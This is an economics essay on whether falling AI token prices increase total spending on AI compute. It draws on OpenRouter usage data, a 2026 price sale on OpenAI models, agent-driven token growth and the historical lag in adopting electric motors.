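In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. AI companies and investors now often cite this "Jevons paradox" to argue that as AI gets cheaper, people will use so much more of it that total spending will rise. According to Fortune (2026), the price of a token has fallen by more than 90% since 2023, while spending on language models has gone up. Token use must therefore have grown more than tenfold.

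If prices fall by 60%, customers pay $0.40 for what used to cost $1.00, so spending rises only if use grows to more than 2.5 times its earlier level (1 ÷ 0.4). The price elasticity of demand is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. A price cut raises spending if the elasticity is above 1 and lowers it if the elasticity is below 1.

Colette Kress said in November 2026 that token prices had dropped by nearly 60% since May, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). To show that use was growing faster, she cited OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of AI models. Its weekly token count had grown 3.5-fold in three months and 35-fold in a year, according to Eastmoney's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026). Those figures exceed the 2.5-fold threshold, but Kress compared general prices with use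 of one fast-growing service.

The table compares prices and use within OpenRouter. The figures for paid tokens come from EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026), and the February comparison comes from the investment firm a16z, which publishes *Jevons or Bust*. The last two rows cover a sale that OpenAI held on the service in the summer of 2026, described in OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*. The growth needed to keep spending level is calculated from the fall in price. The 28% price fall and the changes in spending for the February comparison and the sale are also calculated from the other columns.

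| What was measured | Fall in price | Growth in use | Growth needed to keep spending level | Change in spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid tokens, January to November 2026 | 83% | 44× | 5.8× | 7.6× |
| Tokens since February 2026 | about two thirds | 5× | 3× | 1.7× |
| Paid tokens, latest four weeks to mid-November | 28% | 1.4× | 1.4× | none |
| Terra during the sale | 60% | 5.6× | 2.5× | 2.2× |
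| Luna during the sale | 90% | 13.8× | 10× | 1.4× |

The sale is the best evidence of how customers respond to price, because it can be compared with a third OpenAI model, Sol, which stayed at full price and whose use rose by only 11%. But many customers had switched from other models. Terra and Luna's share of all tokens on OpenRouter rose from 0.7% to 7.8%, and about three quarters of that gain came from other companies' models. Even if customers had kept using every other model as much as before, the sale would have raised total use by only about 8%. A price cut on one model can therefore greatly increase its use while adding little to the demand for chips.

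When the sale ended, the price of both models doubled, but their use over the next six days was still 38% higher than during the sale. Demand was evidently growing fast for reasons other than price, so falling prices don't account for all of the 44-fold growth since January.

Other estimates suggest that cheaper tokens do little by themselves to raise spending. whoisnnamdi's *Tokens Aren't Fungible* analysed OpenRouter's data and found an elasticity of almost exactly 1. EconoTimes reports that one measure of elasticity fell from 5.5 in the second quarter of 2026 to 1.2 in the fourth. Four weeks of flat spending could be temporary, and OpenRouter handles only a small part of global AI use. But if the elasticity stays near 1, a glut of chips would lower prices without bringing in more money, and companies with fixed leases to pay would be in the same trouble as the owners of dark fibre. Newcomer's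 *After Anthropic Euphoria, Nvidia, AMD & the Broader Market* reported in November that critics already compare chipmakers' investments in their own customers with the telecoms bubble.

None of these figures comes from a period when chips were plentiful. Token prices fell in 2026 while rents for accelerators rose, which is possible because better software and newer chips produce more tokens per dollar of rent. OpenAI, for example, says its own model helped cut the cost of serving customers by 20%. If each token needs less computing power, demand for chips can stay flat even while the number of tokens rises sharply.

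### "Good enough" AI and the demand from agents

An essay published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems predicts that demand for large-scale computing will level off. It argues that people do most jobs with ordinary human intelligence, so a model that matches it is good enough for most work. Once free models reach that level, few companies will need to train large ones. Demand for Intel's processors followed a similar pattern. In the 1990s, buyers wanted each new chip because new software slowed their old computers, but browsing, email and video need a limited amount of processing, and existing chips could eventually provide it.

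Customers' choices offer some evidence for this. whoisnnamdi found that the typical OpenRouter customer uses a model far less capable than the best available, and that even at the 90th percentile, tokens come from a model well below the frontier. But price may explain part of that, and customers who now settle for a cheaper model might choose a better one if compute were abundant.

The essay is more convincing about training than about total demand. It predicts that running models will take more computing power, but that much of this work will move to phones and laptops. A personal computer's workload levelled off partly because its owner can watch only one video at a time, whereas a company can run a thousand agents at once without any of them waiting for a person to type.

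Agents already account for 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, according to a Menlo Ventures report cited in Heffernan's *Industrialising Intelligence*. Menlo Ventures is an investment firm that owns a stake in OpenRouter. Agents' use has grown 37-fold since early February 2026, while people's direct use has grown fivefold. Google processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in the spring of 2024, 480 trillion a year later and 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026.

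These counts exaggerate the growth in useful work. An Andreessen Horowitz analysis cited by Heffernan found that more than 85% of agents' tokens on OpenRouter come from text the model has already processed and stored. An agent rereads its instructions and files at every step, which takes much less computing power than reading them the first time. Google's token growth has also slowed, from about 49-fold in the first of those two years to less than sevenfold in the second.

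AI agents can work without rest, but somebody has to pay for what they do. When the cost of a task falls from $5 to $0.50, tasks worth between $0.50 and $5 become worthwhile. Companies were already doing the more valuable ones. Cheap computing power therefore matters most where there are many tasks that are each worth little, such as checking every invoice or answering every pupil's question. YouTube is a good precedent because a single view was worth very little, but there were tens of billions of them a year.

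Altman's tutoring example fits this pattern well. Ten gigawatts would run about 5.7 million H100s, or one for every 280 students if there are 1.6 billion of them. That could plausibly be enough, because one chip can serve many users and students don't all study at once. His cancer example fits badly. At $30 billion to $90 billion per gigawatt, 10 gigawatts would cost $300 billion to $900 billion, and a cure for cancer would be worth far more. If computing power were all that was missing, governments and drug companies would have strong reason to outbid chatbot companies for it. But researchers don't know how to turn computation into a cure, and any drug they found would still need years of clinical trials.

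### What else has to change

In software, a large increase in AI output can lead to a much smaller increase in finished products. Programmers have adopted AI faster than almost any other profession and can distribute a new program worldwide at little cost. Yet Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang reported in September 2026 that AI tools had increased coding activity by up to 180% while the number of software releases rose by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

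This is partly because somebody has to review code before a company can rely on it. Suppose a team spends 40% of its time writing code and 60% deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. If AI made writing code instantaneous, the team could finish at most 1.7 times as much work. The gain might be smaller, because reviewers would have to read more code, which they hadn't written themselves. AI can help with reviewing too, and more compute would allow more of that help, but the company still has to decide how far to trust a review that no person has checked.

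So far, more software releases have not brought proportionately more downloads or use, which suggests a different limit. People have limited time to try new programs, and a second app that does the same job as the first adds little. This limit may loosen if agents become the main users of software.

Companies also adopt AI slowly compared with the growth of computing power. The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI rose from 18% to 22% over eight months, according to an August 2026 report from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. Many of the remaining firms could use a chatbot for $20 a month or less, so the price of computing power is unlikely to be stopping them. They may doubt that AI is reliable, have records that no AI system can read, or see no use for AI in their business.

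Even firms that adopt a technology can take years to benefit from it. Paul David described the best-known case in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990). In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took about two more decades to reach half. Many owners first replaced a steam engine with one large motor, which saved some fuel, but left the rest of the factory unchanged. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which often had to wait until they built a new factory. A software company can reorganise much faster than a factory, but even with cheap AI tokens, a hospital or a bank may not.
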